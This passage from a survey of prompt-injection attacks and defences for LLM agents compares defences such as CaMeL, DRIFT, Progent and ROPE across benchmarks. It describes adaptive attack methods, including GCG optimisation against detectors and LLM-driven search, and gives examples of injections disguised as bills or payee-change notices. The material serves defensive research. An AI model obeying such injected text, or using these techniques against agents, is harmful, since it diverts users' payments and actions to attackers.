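The researchers applied this to 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks. AppWorld simulates a personal assistant with nine consumer apps, VitaBench simulates customer service, and Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line. Some tasks had no suitable place for an attack or failed a check, which left 183 attacks covering 107 tasks. Of these, 104 redirect an action and 79 add one. Participants' text is used in 94 and bystanders' text in 89. Generating the attacks cost about $65 in model fees, or less than 40 cents each.

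### How the defences performed

The main tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent. Each cell below gives the ASR followed by clean utility, both in per cent.

| Defence | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 / 82.5 | 45.9 / 96.0 | 44.4 / 82.2 |
| Repeating the user's request (sandwiching) | 20.8 / 73.6 | 24.7 / 88.8 | 22.2 / 68.9 |
| Marking outside text as data (spotlighting) | 25.0 / 80.4 | 20.0 / 92.6 | 37.8 / 77.8 |
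| DataSentinel | 41.7 / 77.1 | 43.5 / 92.5 | 28.9 / 73.3 |
| PromptArmor | 35.4 / 78.0 | 43.5 / 90.5 | 35.6 / 82.2 |
| MELON | 35.4 / 65.1 | 25.9 / 88.5 | 26.7 / 66.7 |
| DRIFT | 22.9 / 70.5 | 18.8 / 83.7 | 8.9 / 68.9 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 / 33.7 | not run | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.1 / 22.9 | 11.8 / 13.6 | no result |

The detectors DataSentinel and PromptArmor preserved most of the agent's usefulness but often missed the attacks, some of which looked like ordinary records. MELON reruns each step with the user's request hidden. If the agent still proposes a similar tool call, MELON treats the call as prompted by outside text and stops the run. This works less well against redirection, because the agent may make the altered call only when it can see the user's request.

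Of the defences, Spotlighting reduced clean utility the least, by 2 to 5 points. Excluding Meta-SecAlign and CaMeL, DRIFT had the lowest ASR on VitaBench and Terminal-Bench, but it lowered clean utility by 12 to 13 points on each. DRIFT checks tool calls against a list it draws up before the agent reads anything. If the correct recipient is in a file the agent hasn't opened yet, DRIFT leaves that entry blank and doesn't check it later.

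The two lowest sets of ASRs are misleading. Meta-SecAlign is a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and it replaces the agent's own model. It ran on Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller than DeepSeek's model, and the researchers didn't test that Llama model without the training. On AppWorld it reached the hostile text in at most 4 of 48 cases, and one of those attacks succeeded. On VitaBench it reached the text in at most 28 cases, and 10 of those attacks (36%) succeeded. Its scores are therefore low in large part because it didn't get far enough into the tasks to reach the hostile text.

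CaMeL plans the whole task before reading outside text. Its ASR of zero on Terminal-Bench isn't evidence of resistance either, because it never reached any of the hostile text and completed none of the user tasks. On AppWorld it reached the location of the altered text in at most 20 of 48 cases, and even then the model may not have received the text. CaMeL couldn't run on VitaBench because it doesn't work with the benchmark's simulated customer.

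For other defences, the ASR may be too high. When success depends on a tool call, MetaPI counts the attack as successful once the agent requests the call with the required arguments, even if the call never runs. DRIFT and MELON can block calls after the agent requests them, so their ASRs may include attacks they stopped. The results also come from single runs on at most 85 attacks per benchmark, so small differences between defences are unreliable.

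On AppWorld, undefended agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 resisted attacks better than the one using DeepSeek's model, but attacks still succeeded against each of them in more than 20% of cases.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Several of MetaPI's designers had criticised older benchmarks in the February 2026 survey that introduced AgentPI. In it, Wang, Li and colleagues call a task context-dependent if the agent's next step depends on what it has read. They argue that five earlier benchmarks, including AgentDojo, ASB and InjecAgent, lack such tasks and so favour defences that block outside text. By their count, 34 of 41 published defences could not support context-dependent tasks.

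AgentPI's tasks require the agent to select a tool, fill in a value, choose between branches of a plan, make a calculation or follow instructions from a source that the user has named. The strictest defences stopped almost all attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool, but did little against attacks that corrupted a value, a condition or a calculation, because the resulting tool call looked normal. The tests all used GPT-4o mini, an older and relatively weak model.

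The criticism of AgentDojo goes too far. In its bill-paying task, the user names only a file. AgentDojo's check, which *PEAR* (2025) reproduces, requires a payment of 98.70 to a particular account, and the agent can find the amount and account only in the bill. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user's request leaves open, and classes the bill-paying task as one with missing values. In another task, the user leaves even the action open by telling the agent to follow a landlord's notice precisely. However, few AgentDojo tasks force an agent to change its plan, as Li and colleagues found when they built AgentDyn.

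### AgentLure and ARGUS

AgentLure, released in May 2026, consists entirely of context-dependent tasks. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced it along with a defence of the same name. The benchmark has ten tasks in each of four environments (banking, travel, office work and Slack) and combines each task with eight types of attack, making 320 cases. The user's requests are deliberately incomplete, and the attack text refers to the surrounding material. Some attacks arrive through tool results or documents, and others through the agent's memory, installed skills (reusable instructions for particular jobs) or messages from other agents.

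Four experienced agent users wrote the cases, with help from AI tools, and two of the researchers checked them. The checkers agreed that 297 cases met the guidelines. The writers revised the other 23 until they passed.

In a typical case, a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and text in the bill tells the agent to send the same amount to a second account as a service charge. Under MetaPI's rule, a biller may add a charge to its own bill, so the text is an attack only if someone else wrote it. Weng and colleagues assume that someone else did, by tampering with the bill or with the tool that reads it, but the agent sees only the text and not who wrote it.

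ARGUS tries to solve this by checking the reasons for each action. It records which text led to which action and uses a language model to label each passage as benign or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that nothing trustworthy supports. Before the agent changes anything, ARGUS traces the details of the proposed action, such as the recipient and amount, back to the passages that supplied them. It allows the action only if the benign passages alone justify it and the action stays within the user's request. Otherwise, it blocks the action and tells the agent what to verify.

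The tests used GPT-4o mini for both the agent and ARGUS. These are the results for ARGUS and some of the eight other defences:

| Defence | ASR | Clean utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| Marking outside text as data | 34.7% | 92.5% | 40.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 18.8% | 75.0% | 22.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
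| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

ARGUS's ASR was nearly as low as MELON's, and it preserved much more clean utility. There were only 40 clean tasks, so the 5-point gap between ARGUS and the undefended agent amounts to two tasks. Most of the protection depends on labelling passages. When the researchers treated everything the agent read as benign, the ASR rose to 25.0%.

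ARGUS stopped most attacks, but under attack the agent still failed about two-thirds of the user tasks, slightly more than with no defence. Weng and colleagues rank defences by the same combined score as ASB, which doesn't count these failures. An attack can ruin the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal. Even without a defence, at least a third of the attacked cases, allowing for rounding, ended with neither completed.

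Weng and colleagues also had the four writers revise their attacks by hand, with full knowledge of ARGUS and a record of how it had handled each original attack. The attack success rate rose only from 3.8% to 5.9%, though the researchers tested each final rewrite just once. The rate rose most for attacks through messages from other agents, from 2.5% to 15.0%. Such messages normally contain claims about what the user wants, so a false one is harder to spot.

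One of the revised attacks used a forged invoice, so the attacker's account was the only one the agent could find. ARGUS traced the payment to the invoice, found nothing inconsistent and allowed it. The forged invoice is an attack under the owner-authority rule because the forger is not the biller, but an agent can't apply that rule without knowing who wrote the invoice. Weng and colleagues suggest that agents will need signed records and checks on who issued a document.

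## Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt to the defence

Researchers write a fixed attack in advance and use it unchanged against every defence. AgentDojo's "important message" template is an example, and most of the scores so far come from attacks like it. In the last test of ARGUS, people who knew how the defence worked rewrote the attacks to get past it. These adaptive attacks often succeed where fixed ones fail.

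### Two meanings of "adaptive"

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is fully disclosed. For example, an attacker who knows that a detector looks for commands can phrase the attack as a statement. The attacker needs to know the defence but may never see how the agent responds.

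Other papers call an attack adaptive if the attacker tries a text, sees what happens and revises it. The attacker needs feedback but may not know which defence is running, or whether there is one. Many attacks are adaptive in both senses.

An attack can be adapted to an agent and still be fixed with respect to the defence. MetaPI revises its attacks against an agent, then reuses the final text against each defence.

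### From a low score to a claim of robustness

Suppose a paper reports an ASR of 1% on a fixed set of attacks and concludes that the defence is robust. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The attacks in the set rarely succeed when the defence is on.
2. They fail because of the defence.
3. Real attackers would write similar attacks.
4. Real attackers would keep using those attacks after they stopped working.

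The benchmark measures only whether the attacks succeed, and they may fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attack template against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, and it succeeded in 0.3% of cases. A defence that did nothing would therefore look almost perfect with that model and that attack.

A fixed set of attacks may also differ from what real attackers write. AgentDojo's template has been public since 2024 and has a distinctive style, so a detector can catch it without being able to recognise the same goal when it is worded differently.

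The last premise is the least plausible. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark's attacks usually predate the defence. A real attacker comes after the defence is in place and has good reason to try something else.

The problem can be put in one line. Write $\text{ASR}(D,x)$ for the success rate of attack text $x$ against defence $D$, and let $X$ be all the texts an attacker could write, including the benchmark's fixed text $x_0$. Then

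$$\max_{x\in X}\ \text{ASR}(D,x)\ \ge\ \text{ASR}(D,x_0).$$

The benchmark reports how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds. An attacker who can search for a good text will get closer to the highest success rate possible against the defence. A high attack success rate on the benchmark therefore shows that a defence is weak, but a low rate doesn't put an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

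Adaptive tests have the same limitation, since a failed search may only mean that the search was poor. *AutoDojo* recounts how this happened in image recognition, where researchers broke many defences that had done well against fixed attacks, and later broke 13 more that their designers had already tested adaptively.

### Attacks built for particular defences

Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, the benchmark that gives a model a prepared tool output. The defences included detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of outside text and further training on attacks.

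Their main method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of characters to the attacker's instruction. It then replaces pieces of the string one at a time to make a chosen output more probable, such as the start of a call to the attacker's tool. GCG selects the replacements using gradients, which estimate from the model's weights how each change would affect the output. To get past a detector as well, Zhan and colleagues had the search minimise a weighted sum of two losses, one for the agent and one for the detector:

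$$w\,L_{\text{agent}}(x) + (1-w)\,L_{\text{detector}}(x).$$

The first term falls as the agent becomes more likely to obey the text $x$, the second falls as the detector becomes more likely to let it through, and the weight $w$ sets the balance between them.

Every adaptive attack succeeded in more than half of the cases. For one agent, built on Llama 3.1 8B, the original attacks had an ASR of only 9% even without a defence. A trained detector flagged 61% of these original attacks but only 10% of the adapted ones.

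Knowing the defence made the attack much more successful. Against paraphrasing, a string optimised for an undefended Llama agent succeeded 8% of the time, while one optimised to survive paraphrasing succeeded 54% of the time.

These attacks needed full access to the weights of the agent and the detector, and both agents used small models that are now old. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how the defences affected users' ordinary tasks.

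In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported a broader result. Its attacks bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them with an ASR above 90%. The original papers had reported ASRs near zero for most of these defences. None of the 12 was a system-level defence, so the result provides little evidence about defences that restrict the agent's actions.

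### How AutoDojo searches for attacks

AutoDojo, first released in June 2026, automates adaptive testing. It keeps the tasks and environments of AgentDojo and AgentDyn but replaces their fixed attack text with text found by a search. The attacker can't see the model's weights, the agent's reasoning or which defence is running. It knows only the general kinds of defence that exist, and learns how often each text succeeds.

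This is realistic for some attacks. For example, an attacker who plants text that redirects payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive, but not the attempts that failed.

Each search has one goal $g$ and one place to write, such as the body of a bill. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so AutoDojo scores a candidate text $x$ across a set $\mathbb{C}$ of cases in which different user requests lead the agent to the same place:

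$$S_{\mathbb{C}}(x)=\sum_{c\in\mathbb{C}}\mathbb{1}\left[\,g\text{ is performed in case }c\mid x\,\right].$$

The score is the number of cases in which the attack works. The search starts by scoring existing attacks, including AgentDojo's template, and putting them on a ranked list. It then runs for six rounds, each with three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests, reads the five best candidates and their scores. It guesses why some worked better than others and what kind of defence might be active.
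2. The same model writes a new text by revising a good candidate, combining two of them or trying an unused attack strategy.
3. AutoDojo runs the defended agent on the new text, counts the successes and adds the result to the list.

After the last round, AutoDojo returns the best text generated during the search, excluding the attacks it started from.

### What six rounds achieved

The main tests used 57 user tasks from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments, which make 389 attacked cases. These are the results for an agent built on GPT-4o mini:

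| Defence | Clean utility | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Warning before outside text | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Marking outside text as data | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
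| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can make it look stronger than it is. PIGuard scores each sentence an agent is about to read, and the software removes the sentences it flags. It stopped every fixed attack, but more than a quarter of AutoDojo's attacks, which adapt to the defence, got through. DataFilter, a language model trained to delete injected instructions, looked fairly strong when it let through 12.6% of the fixed attacks, but it let through a third of the adapted ones.

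In one banking case, for example, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wanted the money sent elsewhere. PIGuard recognised the fixed template and removed nearly all of it. AutoDojo's version looked like part of the bill, with a small fee and a notice that the payee's account had changed. No sentence read like an order to the agent, so PIGuard removed nothing and the agent paid the attacker.

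AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the template against weak defences, partly because it had to produce new text. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better, so the higher of the two ASRs is a fairer estimate of the risk.

The search found most of its successes early. Against PIGuard, the ASR was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. But those figures are for GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model that is easy to attack. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo's ASR was 8.2% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 5.1% on GPT-5.4 mini and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The fixed attack scored zero on all three, so it missed a weakness each time, but the weakness was much smaller on some models than others.

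*AutoDojo* reports single measurements without confidence intervals, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little. The rise from zero to 28% (109 of 389 cases) for PIGuard is too large to be noise.

### Requests that leave something open

Ma, Li and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much the request leaves to outside text. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details, as when the user asks for a change of address and includes the new address. A request with open parameters gives the action but leaves the agent to find some of the details, as when the user asks it to pay a bill. A request with an open action doesn't specify the action, as when the user tells the agent to complete every task on an online to-do list.

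These are AutoDojo's success rates for each kind of request, again on GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Fully specified (127 cases) | Parameters open (238 cases) | Action open (24 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
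| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

With no defence, the fixed attack showed the same pattern, at 43.3%, 63.9% and 87.5%, so the search didn't create it.

Vague requests are harder to protect because they give a defence less to check against. If the user states the payee's account number, any other number is suspicious. But if the number appears only in the bill, the attacker's account number arrives the same way as the correct one, and the defence can't use the request to tell them apart. When the user also leaves the action open, such as by asking the agent to complete a to-do list, an item added by an attacker looks just like the items the user wanted done. A detector that searches for instructions can't help much, since the agent is supposed to follow the instructions on the list.

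The exact percentages are less reliable than this reasoning. Only four tasks leave the action open, and three of them are in the Slack environment, where attacks succeed most often anyway. Of the 17 fully specified tasks, 13 are in the travel environment and none is in Slack. Some of the apparent effect of vague requests may therefore come from differences between the environments. Banking is the only one of the three environments with all three kinds of request. In banking, AutoDojo's attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent succeeded in 13.9% of fully specified cases, 23.2% of those with open parameters and 66.7% of those with an open action. The last group is a single user task paired with nine attacks.

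In AgentDyn, which has 12 tasks with an open action, vague requests were riskier in the GitHub and shopping environments. But in the daily-life environment, all three kinds of request were about equally vulnerable, possibly because the agent read similar amounts of hostile text whatever the user asked.

Sorting the tasks also takes judgement. AutoDojo classes 17 of the 57 AgentDojo tasks as fully specified, 36 as having open parameters and 4 as having an open action. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) puts 25, 26 and 6 tasks in the same categories, although the two papers share four authors.

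### How system-level defences limit an agent

The pattern mostly disappears with Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, because these defences don't depend only on recognising hostile text. Like CaMeL, they restrict the tool calls an agent may make, but they decide what to allow in different ways.

In CaMeL, one model writes the fixed program from the user's request, and another extracts values from outside text but can't call tools. An email can therefore supply a value to the program but can't add a step. Software records where each value came from and checks every tool call against policies written for that environment.

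*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that checks tool calls against explicit rules. For example, if a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, a language model first writes rules that allow only a search for that email. After the agent reads the list, the model may propose new rules, such as one that lets the agent post a message on Slack. A separate program checks whether the proposed rules permit any new calls. If they do, someone must approve them. Otherwise, they take effect at once.

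Hostile text might lead the model to request more permissions, but it can't grant them. The protection depends on how carefully requests are approved, and approvers can also be preset rules that accept everything. Shi and colleagues reported that 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval and that Progent cut the ASR from 39.9% to 1.0%.

DRIFT (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) relies more on language models while the agent is working. It allows any unplanned call that only reads information. If an unplanned call would change something or contact someone else, a model judges whether it fits the user's request. Another model removes conflicting instructions from what the agent has read. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, the reported ASR fell from 30.7% to 1.4%.

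ROPE checks the origin of important values such as payees and web addresses. It works in four steps:

1. Before any tasks begin, a model lists the tools that can change something and the parameters that could cause harm. It gives each parameter a default rule about where its value may come from, and people review the list.
2. When a request arrives, a model adjusts the rules for that task. It reads the request and trusted facts about the user's account, but no outside text.
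3. As the agent works, ordinary software labels what it reads by origin. It can trust the request, the user's own records, and messages from a sender whom the user named and the platform authenticated.
4. Before a call that changes something, the software checks each important value against its rule.

For a rule $m$ that trusts certain origins, the permitted values at step $t$ are

$$\text{Adm}_t(m)=\{v : v \text{ occurs whole in a text from an origin that } m \text{ trusts}\}.$$

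The software blocks the call if a value governed by such a rule is outside this set. However an attacker rewords a false bill, the account number still comes from an untrusted document. Ma and colleagues prove that rewording untrusted text can't change the decision about a given value, provided the platform's origin labels are accurate. Rewording can still change which calls the agent attempts, and the proof doesn't cover values that ROPE leaves unrestricted, such as the body of an email.

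These designs help explain AutoDojo's results. CaMeL and ROPE base their decisions on origins, so better wording does little to help the attacker. DRIFT relies on models to judge text and behaviour, and its ASR rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. In Ma and colleagues' AgentDyn tests with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, AutoDojo raised DRIFT's ASR from 7.1% to 28.5%. Some system-level defences are therefore easier to adapt to than others.

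There are two reasons to be cautious about these comparisons. Several researchers worked on both AutoDojo and ROPE, and two of them also worked on DRIFT. Also, to save money, AutoDojo searched for attacks on Progent and DRIFT with a cheaper model inside each defence than the final test used. An attacker who searched against the version in the final test might do better.

### What the restrictions cost

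The cost in clean utility depends on both the model and the tasks. These are AutoDojo's results for GPT-4o mini on the two benchmarks:

| Defence | Clean utility, AgentDojo | Clean utility, AgentDyn | Adaptive ASR, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 46.7% | 59.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 18.3% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | not run | not run |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 43.3% | 2.9% |

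Progent appears to have little drawback on AgentDojo but to be nearly useless on AgentDyn, where every task requires the agent to change its plan. How much CaMeL reduces task completion depends on the model. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. With GPT-4o mini, the drop was 40 percentage points. Using CaMeL with o3 also took almost three times as much text.

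ROPE has the best balance in the table, though its own paper puts its clean utility on AgentDyn at 36.7%. The difference is only four tasks out of 60. Its failures show what remains difficult. Across both benchmarks and four models, 51 fixed attacks succeeded against it:

- In 23 cases, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user, which involved no tool call for ROPE to block.
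- In 21 cases, harmful content went to an approved destination, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named.
- In 7 cases, the user had left an important value entirely to text that an attacker could write.

ROPE can also block legitimate work. In one clean run, the user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The payee's account appeared only in the bill, which someone might have altered, so ROPE refused the payment. Of the 96 failed clean tasks in which ROPE blocked a call, 83 had this problem. The same restriction prevents ROPE from paying the wrong account on a forged invoice, as ARGUS did, but it also leaves real bills unpaid.

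ROPE is also less secure when a weaker model adjusts its rules. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3 Flash raised the ASR on AgentDyn from 0.3% to 5.8%, because Gemini 3 Flash loosened many more rules. When Ma and colleagues prohibited all loosening, the ASR fell to zero, but with the cheaper models the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of its tasks.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (November 2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's task, found a similar trade-off. CaMeL had the lowest ASR, under 2%, but the agent using it completed only 13.3% of tasks when there was no attack. The agent completed 74.9% with Progent and 88.9% with the full version of DRIFT.

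### Further tests of system-level defences

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and ran the experiment three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that updates Progent's rules, presenting the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised.

| | Mean ASR | Utility under attack |
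|---|---|---|
| No defence, fixed attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, fixed attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues think that its gentler wording, meant to seem harmless to the model that writes the rules, also made the agent less likely to follow it. The low ASR may therefore be due to a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The attack was adaptive only in that its designers knew about Progent. They used a single template and didn't revise it after each response.

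The average also includes the office workspace, where no attack succeeded even without a defence. The agent read the hostile text, ignored it and answered the user's question. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security products based on this kind of defence, but they present the result as preliminary. The result agrees with tests by Progent's own designers, who used GPT-4o and reported ASRs of about 0.5% to 4.2% under adaptive attacks.

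Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and CaMeL to an agent that types commands, and neither defence measurably improved security on INFUSE, the command-line benchmark. They tested five models on 200 pairs of attack and task for each defence. Progent normally checks a named tool and its parameters, but a typed command is free text that can do several things at once, so the researchers first had to split each command into parts. They limit their conclusion to these adaptations, but the results show that a defence can depend on having clearly separated tools.

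### Are the attackers realistic?

Adaptive tests can give attackers unrealistic advantages, such as the model's weights or complete knowledge of the defence. This is a fair objection to using Zhan and colleagues' numbers to predict attacks on a commercial agent, but AutoDojo's attacker has neither advantage and still gets past PIGuard. Giving the search more information, including PIGuard's internal scores, lowered the ASR from 28.0% to 23.4%. The resulting text was better at getting past PIGuard but worse at steering the agent.

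AutoDojo's attacker can try several texts against the same agent and defence and learn how often each one works. An attacker who plants a single email and never learns whether it worked is weaker, and a company might notice repeated attempts and block them.

Another objection, from *AutoDojo*, is that Nasr and colleagues' attacks often involved people, so other researchers can't easily repeat the process for each new defence. This makes the method unsuitable for ranking defences, since one group's attackers may be more skilled or have more time. But it doesn't weaken the evidence that a particular defence failed, because anyone can save the successful text and run it again.

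Automated attackers avoid this problem, and researchers can now train them as well as prompt them. *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to write injections for AgentDojo and concludes that template attacks greatly understate the worst-case risk for capable models.

How well automated attacks work depends on the target. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr compared GCG and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) on 80 AgentDojo pairs, with no defence in place. In TAP, a language model writes several versions of an attack, a judge scores the agent's response to each, and the next round starts from the best versions.

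On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP reached an ASR of 45.2% and GCG reached 24.1%, although only GCG needed access to the weights. Choosing GCG's token replacements at random worked about as well as using gradients. Lacking access to the weights may therefore be less of a disadvantage than assumed in the first objection.

TAP's best ASR against GPT-5 was only 4.7%, though across four separate searches it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs. GPT-5 often asked for more details instead of acting, which stopped the attack. Strings that GCG had optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so attackers can't simply prepare them on a small model and reuse them on a stronger one.

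The attacks that did work on GPT-5 looked like the documents the agent expected to find, or presented the malicious action as something it had to do before finishing the user's task. They rarely tried to override the user. AutoDojo's false billing notice worked the same way.

The strength of the attacker's model mattered too. When Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr used TAP to search for a single attack that would work across many tasks, attacks written by GPT-5 mini succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.4% of cases, compared with 4.7% for attacks written by GPT-5. A low ASR in an adaptive test may therefore rise when researchers repeat the test with a stronger attacker model.

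## How many tries the attacker gets, and how current models score

An attacker who can send fifteen emails has a better chance than one who can send a single email, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. The developers of the strongest models publish such rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. Many of these rates come from benchmarks that the security company Gray Swan built from public competitions.

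### From one attempt to many

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 measures attack success in two ways. An attempt is one attack on the agent in one scenario, and the attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. For Gray Swan's current benchmark, the card gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

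Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. A single attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$S_k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Anthropic reports that one attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time. For fifteen attempts, the formula gives $1-0.998^{15}$, or about 3.0%, but the reported figure is 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even a single-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

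The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If scenario $i$ has its own success probability $p_i$ and there are $n$ scenarios, the average chance of success within $k$ attempts is

$$\bar S_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]\ \le\ 1-(1-\bar p)^k,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. The inequality holds because $1-(1-p)^k$ rises steeply at first and then flattens out (it is concave, so this is a case of Jensen's inequality). For $k$ above 1, the two sides are equal only if every scenario is equally risky. Once an attack has worked in a scenario, further successes there raise the attempt-level rate but add nothing to the scenario-level rate.

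In a hypothetical benchmark with 28 scenarios, the same number as Gray Swan's, attacks never work in 27 scenarios and work 5.6% of the time in the other. The average success rate for one attempt is 5.6%/28, or 0.2%. With fifteen attempts, the chance of at least one success in the weak scenario is 58%, and the average is 58%/28, or 2.1%. These averages are close to Anthropic's two figures, though many other mixtures of strong and weak scenarios would fit them too.

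In another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 operated a computer through its graphical interface in 14 scenarios, and an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each. The attacker succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800, and according to the card, every success came in the same scenario.

The next table compares the formula's predictions with reported results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that The Decoder covered in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

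| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent and equally risky | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |
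| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |

So extrapolating from a single-attempt rate to many attempts overstates how many scenarios an attacker can break. But the average rate understates the risk to a company whose agent does the job in the weak scenario. In Opus 5's one weak computer-use scenario, about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, an attacker making fifteen independent attempts would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

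The single-attempt rate matters more when an attacker doesn't care which victim they reach. Anthropic points out that one hostile text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read a page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the expected number of compromised agents is 20. Expected values add even when outcomes aren't independent, but the actual number could vary widely because agents running the same model may all obey the text or all ignore it.

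### The Agent Red Teaming competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition behind the first of Gray Swan's two main benchmarks. Participants tried to make 22 models break their deployment rules in 44 scenarios. They submitted 1.8 million attacks, and over 60,000 of them succeeded.

That is a success rate of about 3.3%, which includes beginners' efforts and ideas that never worked. The organisers turned the winning entries into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. They used a stricter language-model judge to remove doubtful successes, then sampled up to five good attacks for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour, which gave 4,700 attacks.

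With 22 models and 44 behaviours, this procedure could produce at most 4,840 attacks. At least 940 of the 968 model–behaviour combinations must therefore have supplied a successful attack, so nearly every model failed at least once on nearly every behaviour.

The organisers then ran the selected attacks against 19 models, including some that were not in the competition, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Most agents broke the rules on nearly all the behaviours within 10 to 100 queries per behaviour. All 19 models are now old.

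Choosing winners makes the attacks much stronger than a typical submission, so an ASR on ART doesn't estimate how often ordinary attackers succeed. It also favours later models. Suppose two models can each be fooled by 100 texts, 20 of which fool both. Participants attack the first model and find all 100 texts that fool it. On a benchmark made from those texts, the first model has an ASR of 100% and the second has 20%. The models are equally weak, but nobody has looked for the other 80 texts that fool the second.

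Selecting attacks that transfer, meaning they also work on models other than the one they were written for, reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. A new model may share the weaknesses common to older models or have quite different ones, and measuring those different weaknesses requires attacking the new model itself.

By mid-2026, ART no longer distinguished the strongest models from one another. Anthropic stopped reporting ART scores when it released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases.

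### The indirect prompt injection benchmark

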